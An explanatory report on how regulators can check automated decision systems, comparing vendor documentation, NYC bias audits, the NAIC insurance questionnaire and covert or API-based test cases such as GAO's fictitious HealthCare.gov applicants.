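# How regulators can audit automated decision systems with their own test cases

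## Automated decisions and the ways to check them

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines a decision about a person or a transaction. Benefit offices use these systems to award or refuse payments, employers use them to filter job applications, and lenders and insurers use them to set terms. Some use machine learning, in which developers fit a model to past data, while others simply apply rules that a person wrote. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers both kinds.

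A public authority can judge an automated decision system in two ways. In a documentation review, it reads the records, test results and explanations that the system's maker or user supplies. In a regulator-run test, the authority, or someone acting for it, chooses the cases, submits them and records the system's decisions.

### From input to decision

An automated decision system usually takes in facts about a person (the input) and turns them into a score, a number that estimates something such as the chance that a borrower will repay. It then compares the score with a threshold that someone has set beforehand, and the decision depends on whether the score is above or below it. Some systems instead set a price directly from the score. In one of the ICO's examples, an insurer analyses drivers' social media posts, classes each driver as "safe" or "unsafe", converts the class into a risk score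 and bases the premium on that score.

Different organisations can own different parts of this path. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the EU's Court of Justice, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that SCHUFA would owe her no fuller explanation because it had not decided anything, and that the lender could not give one because it did not have the information. The Court of Justice closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision wherever the lender draws strongly on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the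 Court relied on the German court's account that too low a score led to refusal in almost every case.

Governments differ on how much of the work software must do before their rules apply. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes any system that replaces or assists an official's judgment, even one that only shows a score to the officer who decides. It excludes a program that only applies an age limit written into a regulation. California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking. In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* counts a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". For involvement to be meaningful, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) requires the reviewer to have the authority to change the outcome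 before it reaches the person, and to review every case rather than make occasional spot checks.

These definitions matter to someone planning a test mostly because the tester must choose which result to record. If a clerk reviews the system's recommendation, the tester can record either that recommendation or the letter the claimant eventually receives, and the two may differ. The DRCF's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by a forum of four UK regulators, uses the term "decision architecture" for the software together with the human review around it. A clerk who confirms whatever appears on the screen is part of that architecture but does not check the recommendations.

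### Who holds what information

The vendor (the "provider" in the EU's AI Act) is the organisation that builds or sells the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make its decisions. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a public body that develops a system for its own use can be both vendor and deployer. The regulator is the public authority that enforces the law against vendors and deployers. Under the AI Act, national "market surveillance authorities" do this. An independent auditor is a person or body outside the vendor and the deployer that examines the system and reports on it.

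The DRCF observes that developers usually know more about a system than the organisation that deploys it, which in turn knows more than the regulator or the people affected. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes three levels of access. An investigator with white-box access has the model's internals and its training data. Grey-box access covers the logs and settings around the model but not the model itself, and is usual for a company that bought the model from a supplier. An investigator with black-box access has only the inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside, and the paper's typical example is an external regulator.

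For testing, black-box access has to mean being able to submit inputs and see the outputs, without seeing the code, the model or the training data. Someone who can only observe past decisions cannot submit new cases.

Some regulators can go beyond this level. The UK's competition authority, for instance, can require businesses to hand over data and code. Regulators without such a power are less likely to get this access, since AI firms are reluctant to open up their models, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). Even the fullest access does not reveal everything a system does. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and ordinary users often see behaviour that never comes up in a controlled test, although the vendor's own staff have much deeper technical access.

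### Documents and past records

A regulator can gather four kinds of evidence: documents, code, records of past decisions, and the system's answers to test cases that the regulator submits. Documents are the easiest to collect. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines the algorithm register of a Dutch municipality, which lists 18 systems in current use. One is Avola, a tool that caseworkers consult when they decide whether someone qualifies for welfare. The register covers Avola's datasets, the discretion that caseworkers keep, the complaints procedure and the articles of law that the tool implements. An inspector can learn from the register which rules Avola should apply, but not whether it applies them correctly to a particular claimant. A vendor's own file may also include test results, such as the bias audits that New York City's hiring-tool law requires.

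Records of past decisions show more directly what happened to people. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) used five years of real decision data from a public employment agency to look for disparities between groups at each stage of recruitment. Such audits are uncommon, and the paper notes that there is little evidence on how deployed public-sector systems behave inside the organisations that run them. Sometimes the evidence comes out only through a lawsuit. In Arkansas, legal aid groups and beneficiaries sued the state over a scoring tool that had sharply cut home-care hours under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recounts that disclosure during the litigation revealed that the algorithm assigned too few hours and did not account for certain conditions. The state replaced the tool in 2019.

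Records make it hard to isolate the effect of one feature because real people's features are often correlated. For example, if an agency rejects self-employed claimants more often than others, those claimants may also have higher rents or have left more of the form blank. The analyst has to separate these possible causes using only the variables the agency stored.

### Six inspection methods

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published the fullest catalogue of technical methods for regulators, *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021). It focuses on social media, and some of its methods apply better than others to benefit claims or job applications.

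| Method | What the auditor does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the source code, or a plain-English description of its steps | What did the developers design the system to do, and which objective does it optimise? |
| User survey | Asks people about their experience | Which problems do people report that deserve a closer look? |
| Scraping audit | Runs a program that collects what a website displays | What does the system show, how often, and to the advantage of which groups? |
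| API audit | Exchanges data with the system through an interface for other programs (an API) | What does the system return for a given request, across a large number of requests? |
| Fake-account ("sock-puppet") audit | Runs programs that pose as users with chosen characteristics | What would a person with this profile experience? |
| Crowd-sourced audit | Recruits real users who record what they receive | What do actual people get, and does it vary with who they are? |

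A code audit is the only one of the six methods that directly examines the system's objective. Australia's competition regulator used one against the hotel-booking site Trivago and, the DRCF reports, found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. The Ada Lovelace Institute is cautious about the method because hardly any engineer on a large platform understands the whole codebase, and harmful behaviour can rarely be traced to a single line, since it arises when the code interacts with the data. These problems are probably less serious for a benefits system of modest size. The Institute expects a small, self-contained component to be much easier to audit, and one of its examples is a DNA-matching program in which reviewers found an undisclosed function that discarded data and could wrongly include people as possible matches.

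The other methods work from outside the system and differ in how much the auditor controls. Surveys depend on people's memory and their willingness to answer frankly. Scraping gives more reliable data but doesn't let the auditor run an experiment. Researchers who scraped the job platforms TaskRabbit and Fiverr could check whether workers' race and gender correlated with their place in the search results, but had no data on where the workers lived. Customers may reasonably prefer someone nearby, and distance and race are correlated in a segregated city, so distance rather than discrimination could have explained part of any racial gap. Crowd-sourced audits have the same weakness, although they capture what real people see. One research team used a browser extension to collect prices from 340 shoppers and identified stores that charged people different amounts for the same product.

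Auditors who write their own test cases choose every detail in them, so the most important methods for regulator-run tests of decision systems are those that let auditors submit such cases, through an API or a fake account. A housing office, for example, has no public page of decisions to scrape, but it does have a channel for receiving claims. However, a fake user only approximates a real one, and an API built for the regulator might not return the same results as the live service.

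### Test scenarios and right answers

A test scenario is a case, or a sequence of cases, that a tester constructs and submits to see what the system decides. Its usefulness depends on having something to compare the result with. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* describes an older tradition of field experiments on discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical job applications under different names. The researchers can detect discrimination from differences in the replies, without knowing whether the applicant deserves an interview.

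A system can treat everyone alike and still be wrong, so a regulator often needs a reference answer, the decision that a correct system should give. It has to fix that answer before running the test so that nobody can adjust it to suit the result. In the Gender Shades study, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of people with a wide range of skin types through commercial face-analysis systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ and compared each system's guess at the person's gender with a label they already had. The systems misclassified darker-skinned women most often. When researchers repeated the audit a year later, all three companies had released new versions, and error rates for that group had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 per cent.

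Gender Shades also shows how narrow such a test is. The Ada Lovelace Institute distinguishes a bias audit, which checks one hypothesis about inputs and outputs, from a regulatory inspection, which covers the whole system and the organisation around it. A system that passes a test for gender bias may still have other faults. If it fails, the test does not identify the cause, which is why the DRCF suggests that regulators could treat output tests as a first step before examining how the system works internally.

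### An invented example: housing support

Developers can rarely measure directly how well a system serves its purpose, so they tune it to a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for that purpose. The two usually move together well enough. Harmful optimisation occurs when they diverge and the system improves the proxy in ways that injure people or breach a legal duty. Proxies used as inputs can also mislead. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Jordan's Takaful programme, which ranks households for cash assistance, drew criticism for misclassifying poor families based on indicators such as their utility consumption.

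The following case is invented but realistic. A city housing office buys a system that approves or rejects claims for housing support. The office is the deployer, and the software company that sells it the system is the vendor. By law, entitlement depends on household size, rent and average income over the past six months. The office wants shorter queues, so the vendor tunes the system to cut staff time per claim.

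Claims from people with irregular income take longer to process. A caseworker can confirm a fixed salary from one payslip, but someone who works changing shifts or short contracts sends in six months of uneven payments that a caseworker has to add up and query. The time a claim takes to check does not affect entitlement. But approving such a claim takes perhaps an hour of work and quickly rejecting it takes almost none, so a system that tends to reject these claims will score better on the measure it was built to improve. This can happen without anyone at the vendor intending or noticing it.

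Suppose the income limit for a single tenant at a certain rent is €1,400 a month. The regulator writes a claim from a tenant who earned €600 and €1,800 in alternate months, an average of €1,200, and who meets every other condition. The reference answer is to approve. If the system rejects the claim, the regulator has found one wrong decision. The cause might be the staff-time target, but it could just as well be a fault in how the software reads payslips.

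The vendor's file on the same system could be entirely accurate. It might report that staff time per claim fell by a third and that the system agreed with experienced caseworkers on the great majority of past claims, most of which came from people on steady wages. It might even state the tuning target, which an inspector could not learn from any single decision. But an inspector with only the file would have to guess how that target affects shift workers. The regulator's own test cases would show that shift workers lose, though an inspector with only those results would have to guess why.

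## What vendor documents can show a regulator

A documentation review starts with the vendor's file on the system. The EU's AI Act classes most software that awards benefits, screens job applicants or scores borrowers as high-risk, and Annex IV lists what the vendor of a high-risk system must put in its file. The list includes the system's intended purpose, the origin and preparation of the training data, the vendor's test results, its measures against known risks and the changes it makes over the system's life. The vendor must also state what it designed the system to optimise. In the housing example, an accurate entry would be "staff time per claim".

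The reviewer compares each part of the file with something else, such as the law, the deployer's practice or another part of the file, but she always has to take some of the contents on trust.

| Part of the file | What the reviewer can check | What she takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the stated use fits the law and the deployer's actual use | That the developers really tuned the system for the stated objective |
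| Training data | Whether the vendor had a right to the data, and whether they cover the people the system will judge | That the description matches the data the vendor used |
| Vendor's test results | Whether the vendor tested the relevant groups and reported errors for each | That the vendor chose fair cases, ran them on the current version and left nothing out |
| Risk controls | Whether a named person is responsible for each known risk and can stop the system | That staff apply the controls on a busy day |
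| Change log | Whether the vendor retested after each change | That the log is complete |

Suppose a reviewer opens the housing vendor's file. She compares the system's stated purpose with the housing law, which bases entitlement on average income over six months. She then looks in the data section for people with irregular income and finds few. The headline test result is that the system agreed with caseworkers on the great majority of past claims. With so few of these people in the data, she doubts that result, because a system could reject every shift worker and still achieve it. So she asks the vendor for the agreement rate among claimants whose pay varies. That figure may reveal the harm without any new test cases. If the vendor never calculated it, somebody has to run the system to find out.

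Some facts about a system never show in its decisions, however many cases a tester submits. Two systems can return the same answer to every test case even though one vendor trained its model on medical records it had no right to use. A plan to retrain the model in March doesn't affect its outputs in February. A tester could in principle run into a known fault, but one that appears only when two members of a household claim on the same day might take thousands of cases to hit by chance. The tester could find that condition straight away in the vendor's fault log.

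### Self-assessment under the AI Act

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a vendor can demonstrate that a high-risk system complies with the Act: internal control (Annex VI) and assessment by a "notified body" (Annex VII), an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out such assessments. Under Annex VI, the vendor checks its own quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, confirms that it developed the system as the documentation describes, and signs a declaration of conformity, all without outside involvement. The Act prescribes this route for systems used in benefits, hiring and credit, and involves notified bodies mainly for biometric systems such as face recognition.

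When a regulator asks for the file on a benefits system, the vendor may well be the only party that has assessed the system. The file may still be accurate. A vendor that signs an untrue declaration risks a penalty, and the Act gives authorities some powers to test systems themselves. But the vendor chose the test cases and decided which error rate was acceptable, and it had a financial interest in selling the system.

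Buscemi and colleagues grouped the Act's obligations under eleven requirements and listed methods for verifying them. They label each method either a control, which checks procedures and safeguards, or a test, which empirically evaluates how the system behaves. All seven methods for human oversight are controls. One is to confirm that an operator can take over from the system at any time, and an office could pass this check even if its caseworkers never used their override button. Five of the seven methods for technical robustness are tests, but even for these the assessor mostly has to establish whether somebody has already run the test, for instance whether the vendor has exposed the system to extreme loads. An assessor could do this from the vendor's report without running the system. The list is a researchers' proposal with no official status, so a stricter assessor could demand more.

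### The US insurance questionnaire

US state insurance regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), have drafted a questionnaire for examiners called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, formerly the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Version 5.0, in the August papers of NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), has four parts. In Exhibit A, the insurer counts its AI systems in each area of business, as well as the models that directly affect consumers or could materially affect its finances. In Exhibit B, it describes how it governs them. Exhibit C covers individual high-risk models, and Exhibit D covers the data behind them, with rows for 25 types, from aerial imagery to voice analysis.

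Exhibit C comes closest to a technical examination. For each model, the insurer gives the version, the known limitations, the date of the last test and any action an authority has taken over its use. The insurer also explains whether the model makes decisions or only advises, and how it tested the outputs for problems such as unfair discrimination. The insurer describes these tests in its own words, and no exhibit provides for the examiner to submit test cases.

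The insurer also has considerable control over which models appear in Exhibit C, because the draft lets it define "high risk." An insurer that rates its claims model "moderate" could leave it out. Regulators have partly addressed this problem in version 5.0, which explicitly requests an inventory of models, according to the summary of changes to NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*. The insurer has to list each model's risk level before safeguards are applied, so an examiner can at least question a suspiciously low rating for a claims model. Insurers must now also cite the document and page that support their answers on governance.

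Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began piloting the questionnaire in March 2026 and planned to continue through September. NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) records that they used it in examinations of how insurers treat customers, in financial examinations and in more general inquiries. The results NAIC published in August concern the questionnaire itself and include no findings on whether any insurer's model treated customers unlawfully. States and companies had asked for clearer definitions and instructions, and the regulators rewrote them, aiming to adopt a final version at their autumn meeting.

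At the working group's August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of the insurance rating agency AM Best said that, to convince him, a company should be able to produce a case in which a person challenged a model's result, changed it or stopped the process. He considered a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to any change. Insurers most consistently told him that a human is in the loop, but they mostly said so in conversation, and he had seen little documentation. His standard would be useful to any reviewer with limited time, because a company can write a policy quickly but probably can't produce a dated record of an overturned decision unless someone overturned one.

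### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

For a tool that picks candidates, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the number of people who advanced divided by the number who applied. The auditor then compares the groups:

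impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

In the city's worked example, 412 of 797 white applicants advance (52 per cent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 per cent), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaching that law, although other discrimination law would still apply.

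For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This measure can hide a gap among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But the top 20 scorers could all be men, and an employer that interviewed only those 20 would interview no women.

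The audit has no reference answer either. It compares groups but doesn't check whether the candidates who advanced could do the job, so a tool that picked people at random would do very well on it.

An independent auditor does the calculations, but an audit under the law is still a form of documentation review because the cases normally come from the vendor or the employer. Auditors must use records of the tool's past use unless there are too few for a statistically significant audit. In the city's example, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives the auditor data it has collected from several employers.

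### How employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether its use of a tool meets this definition. If one employer gives the software's score and the interview 40 per cent each, with the rest for references, its use falls outside the law as long as the score never overrules other conclusions. A competitor that gives the same software's score 50 per cent, more than any other criterion, is covered.

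*Null Compliance* (2024) examined what employers did with this freedom in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers, which had no published audit that the students could find, were not necessarily breaking the law. Some presumably used no such software, some had decided that theirs fell outside the definition, and some may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether the absence of an audit is lawful.

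The reports that the students found were mostly favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. However, several auditors told interviewers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad audit because the maximum penalty is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff win a much larger discrimination claim. The students' study could not prove that employers held back bad results, but its figures are what one would expect if they did.

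### What 116 published audits contain

In a later study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every bias audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. There was no central register, and the search took hundreds of hours. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable with the nine in 386, because an audit is included even if only one of its many ratios was low.

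The quality of the data varied widely. Three-quarters of the reports used records of past decisions and 16 per cent used test data, while the researchers could not tell what the rest used. Some auditors had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, and some test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. A reader can learn nothing about the tool from such numbers. Even with real records, a reader often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit, because the law lets auditors pool data from many employers.

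Many audits also lacked information about the applicants. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the law lets auditors leave these people out of the ratios as long as they report how many there are. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference they could make. Let x be the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all of them belonged to one group, and the tool had selected either none or all of them, that group's selection rate would lie between these limits:

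selected ÷ (applied + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

The city's worked example has 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black applicants, the selection rate for that group could be anywhere from 170 ÷ 640 to 420 ÷ 640, or 27 to 66 per cent, and the impact ratio of 0.84 would become a range from 0.51 to 1.27. Where published audits gave the number of missing applicants, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. When they spread them across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share dropped to 28 per cent. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty in documents that some vendors presented as proof of fairness.

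### One problem or seventeen

In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in the published bias audits of 32 companies, while state auditors who reviewed the same set found at least 17 potential violations.

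The fullest account is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI, a consultancy that itself performs these bias audits. The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Both teams read the same companies' published audits, so the difference in their findings probably reflects how carefully each team read them. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and access to the city's technology office, but had made little use of either. A documentation review evidently needs a set procedure and technical help, even when the documents are public and fairly short.

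The 17 potential violations also concern the audits and their publication. They do not show that any of the tools discriminated, and a company with flawless paperwork could still have a discriminatory tool. Both reviews covered only companies that had published an audit.

The Comptroller's staff checked how the city handled complaints by calling its 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools. 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department, and the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The staff would have been unlikely to learn this from the written procedures alone.

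The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and to use interviews, demonstrations of the tools and reviews of system documentation. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the state auditors had identified, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence that non-compliance is widespread. That lack of evidence means little, because most test complaints were misdirected. It is also unclear how far the department could investigate on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* described the law as giving it no proactive investigatory powers, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found proactive enforcement to be allowed but rare. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026)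 orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Which question to ask the vendor

Local Law 144 requires the same information about every hiring tool. A regulator that can obtain only limited information may do better to choose what to ask for based on the harm it is worried about. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) argues for this using an economic model in which a regulator oversees a company that builds a prediction algorithm.

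In the paper's main example, a lender predicts which borrowers will default. Its interests differ from the regulator's, perhaps because it wants to take more risk, or because it does not mind if its scores lead to racial gaps in approvals. The lender's algorithm is too complex for the regulator to examine in full, so the regulator sees only a simplified description, which the paper represents as a linear regression of the algorithm's predictions on a few variables. The regulator decides in advance what this description will cover, and the lender then builds the algorithm that suits it best within the regulator's limits.

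A "targeted" description of a lender's algorithm covers the variables most closely tied to the distortion the regulator fears. For racial disparities, these are the variables that differ most between groups. For excessive risk, they are the ones that signal how repayment changes in a recession. Many existing explanation tools are instead built to find the variables that best summarise the predictions overall, an approach Blattner and colleagues call "agnostic". The variables behind a typical prediction may have little to do with the distortion, so the lender can satisfy the regulator on those variables and distort the algorithm elsewhere. In an earlier version of the paper, Blattner and colleagues show that a single well-chosen piece of information can remove the distortion if the lender wants to distort only one aspect of its predictions. If there are more ways to distort than the description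 can cover, some distortion remains.

The researchers tried this on credit bureau data. They built a credit score from more than 500 features of over 200,000 borrowers and simulated different kinds of regulation:

| Regulation | Gap in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 percentage points |
| Lender must use a very simple model | 3.5 points |
| Complex model, agnostic description | 0.9 points |
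| Complex model, targeted description | Close to zero |

The very simple model also predicted default considerably worse, while the score under the targeted description still predicted it well. This was a simulation, and real lenders and examiners may behave less neatly, but the result suggests that a regulator gains more from asking a targeted question than from requiring an algorithm simple enough to read in full.

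Blattner and colleagues argue that regulators should not simply punish lenders for bad results, because honest lenders can have them too. Defaults rise in an unexpected recession, and approval gaps can widen when the mix of applicants changes. A lender that feared punishment for such results might reject all risky applicants, including many who would have repaid.

In the housing example, a reviewer who asks the vendor what drives the system's decisions will probably hear about rent, household size and income. That answer would be true but not much help with her concern, which is that the system rejects people whose claims take a long time to check. She could instead ask which features are unusually common among claims that the system rejected but caseworkers would have approved. If the answer is uneven monthly pay, she has found the distortion without the vendor having to reveal any code.

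To ask that question, the regulator must already suspect what is wrong, and she must rely on the answer. In the economic model, she always receives a true description of the lender's algorithm, but a vendor that writes its own description can make mistakes or describe last year's version of the system.

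## How regulators get their own test cases into a system

A regulator that does not want to depend on the vendor's description of a system has to submit its own cases to the system. It can apply covertly as a member of the public, get access to a test account or API, run a copy of the system in its own laboratory, or write the cases and require the deployer to run them. These methods differ in how much of the real decision process they test and in who knows about the test.

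| Channel | What goes in | What comes out | Who could interfere | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert application | A complete application with documents | The letter or payment a real applicant would get | Hardly anyone, as long as the cover holds | Staff time on every case, plus any money the system pays out |
| Test account or API | Data records, in thousands if necessary | A score or recommendation for each record | The vendor or deployer, which can recognise the tester's traffic | A secure interface, separate from live cases |
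| Copy in a laboratory | Any data the regulator holds, as often as it likes | Every output of the software | The vendor, which supplies the copy | Computers, test data and stand-ins for outside databases |
| Test bank run by the deployer | Cases that the regulator wrote | The results that the deployer reports | The deployer's staff, who see the cases | Writing the cases; the deployer pays for the rest |

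### Covert applications

A covert application goes through the same steps as a real one: the web form, the document upload, the automated checks, the clerk's review and the final letter. The deployer doesn't know about the test, so it cannot treat the tester differently. But the work is slow, because someone has to create a believable applicant, produce matching documents and reply to letters, perhaps for months. The tester also sees only the final outcome, so it may be unclear whether the software or the clerk produced it.

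Many systems also look applicants up in other databases. Suppose the housing office's system checks each claimant's pay against tax records. An invented shift worker has no tax record, so the system may reject her for that reason alone, and the regulator would learn nothing about how it treats irregular pay. The regulator could ask the tax authority to add a fake record, but then more people would know about the test. It could instead recruit real shift workers to apply, but it would lose some control over details such as their rents and households.

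The tester also needs legal permission, since a covert claimant makes false statements on an official form. The EU's general law on product checks lets market surveillance authorities acquire samples under a cover identity and take them apart for evidence. Article 74(5) of the AI Act adds that they may use this power remotely, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the current text. The power suits products that an inspector can buy, but it is much less clear whether it also covers a false claim for housing support.

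### The covert tests of HealthCare.gov

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has used covert applications for more than a decade to test a large automated eligibility system, the federal Marketplace for health insurance. GAO is the audit office of Congress, not a regulator, and it can recommend changes but cannot order them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, runs the Marketplace, where people buy subsidised private insurance through HealthCare.gov under the Affordable Care Act. The Marketplace's software compares each applicant's details with government records, such as those of the tax and social security agencies. If something does not match, the Marketplace asks the applicant for documents. The government pays the subsidy directly to the insurer, and CMS put the total for 2024 at nearly $124 billion.

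In *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, Bagdoyan (2025), GAO's director of forensic audits, described the latest tests to Congress. GAO invented 20 people. In October 2024, it applied for insurance for four of them for the rest of that year, stating incomes that qualified for a subsidy. The tests included Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. GAO's staff tried to act as ordinary consumers would, phoning when the website told them to. When a test called for documents, they made counterfeits with publicly available equipment and software.

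| Applicant | Route | Identity check | Proof the Marketplace requested | What GAO sent as proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HealthCare.gov | Passed with counterfeit documents | Income, citizenship | Nothing |
| 2 | HealthCare.gov | Passed with counterfeit documents | None | Nothing |
| 3 | Broker, by phone | No documents requested | Social Security number, income, citizenship | Counterfeit proof of citizenship, which the Marketplace accepted |
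| 4 | Broker, by phone | No documents requested | Social Security number, income, citizenship | Nothing |

All four applicants received fully subsidised insurance for November and December, at a cost of about $2,350 a month. The Marketplace also told applicant 4 that it had confirmed the applicant's income from documents, although GAO had sent none.

Some of the automated checks worked. The online identity check stopped both applicants who used the website until they submitted counterfeit identification. The brokers' software flagged both clients' Social Security numbers as unverified, under a requirement that CMS had introduced that same month. Each broker then phoned the Marketplace's call centre without the applicant on the line, and the application went through with the invalid number. A tester who had sent records straight to the matching software would have seen the correct warning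 but would not have learned that a broker could bypass it by phone.

Not all of the approvals are evidence of a malfunction. GAO applied so late in the year that the deadlines for sending documents fell after the insurance had ended, so the Marketplace may have followed its own timetable.

GAO had more time to observe the tests for 2025, when it sought insurance for all 20 invented people. The Marketplace approved 19, and GAO abandoned the other application because the broker stopped responding. The Marketplace later cancelled one person's insurance because GAO had not sent the proof of citizenship it requested. In September 2025 the other 18 still had insurance, with subsidies totalling more than $10,000 a month. If all 18 policies had run since January, the subsidies had cost the government over $90,000 by then.

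The results resembled those of GAO's earlier tests for 2014, 2015 and 2016, which also covered state marketplaces and the special enrolment period, when people can sign up outside the usual season. In September 2016 GAO reported that federal and state marketplaces had approved its fictitious applicants, and that nearly all of these applicants kept their coverage after sending fictitious documents or none.

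CMS responded, and by January 2019 it required applicants to enter a Social Security number or declare, under penalty of perjury, that they had none. GAO accepted that this substantially addressed its recommendation on unverified numbers. A reviewer who looked at the change log would have found a completed fix, but in 2024 GAO still got insurance using numbers that had never been issued.

### Adding data and documents

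Twenty applicants cannot show how common a problem is among real enrollees, so GAO also analysed the Marketplace's records. In the 2023 data, it found more than 29,000 Social Security numbers with over a year's worth of subsidised insurance in that one year. One number appeared on more than 125 policies. About 58,000 numbers matched records of people who had died.

These figures indicate scale, but they don't prove that any particular enrollee committed fraud, because typing errors also produce duplicates. CMS also told GAO that it deliberately allows a second enrollment under the same number so that a victim of identity theft can still get insurance. In a covert test, GAO knew that its applicants did not exist, so there was no such doubt about individual cases.

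GAO then read CMS's documents on managing fraud. In its most recent fraud risk assessment, from 2018, CMS had rated as low the likelihood that applicants would use fraudulent documents to resolve mismatches. CMS defined a low likelihood as meaning that the problem was unknown or very rare, with no reports of it occurring. Yet the same assessment mentioned GAO's earlier covert tests, in which it had occurred. The rating alone would probably have reassured an inspector, but those tests made the mistake easy to see.

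All these results were preliminary. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026), published in July, still described the investigation as ongoing. That report used documents and interviews to examine the weakness the brokers had exposed, and found that CMS took only limited steps to confirm that consumers had agreed to what brokers did in their name. Three state marketplaces that GAO examined had stronger controls, such as one-time passcodes. GAO recommended that CMS adopt stronger controls, and the health department agreed.

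GAO designed its tests to find people who get insurance when they shouldn't. The tests could not detect the opposite error, in which an eligible person loses insurance. That error matters too. *Big Win Sets Up Democrats To Intensify Probe of Trump’s Obamacare Purge* (Appleby, 2026) reported that the government cancelled the insurance of 760,000 people on the grounds that their enrolments were unauthorised, and that lawmakers wanted answers about the process. To test for wrongful cancellations, an auditor would need test applicants who were entitled to keep their insurance. The housing regulator likewise needs test cases with valid claims, because it suspects that the system rejects such claims.

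### Test accounts and APIs

With an API, the housing regulator could submit 200 versions of the same person's claim in an afternoon, each with a different pattern of monthly pay averaging €1,200. It might also receive the score behind each decision. The regulator could then see the scores move closer to the rejection threshold as pay became more uneven, even if most of the claims were still approved.

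However, an API often skips part of the process. It might accept monthly pay as a row of numbers, whereas real claimants upload payslips that the software has to read. Sending the same claim through both channels can help the regulator locate an error. If the API approves the shift worker but the public website leads to a rejection, the software probably misread her payslips or the clerk made a mistake. If both channels reject her, the scoring model is the more likely cause.

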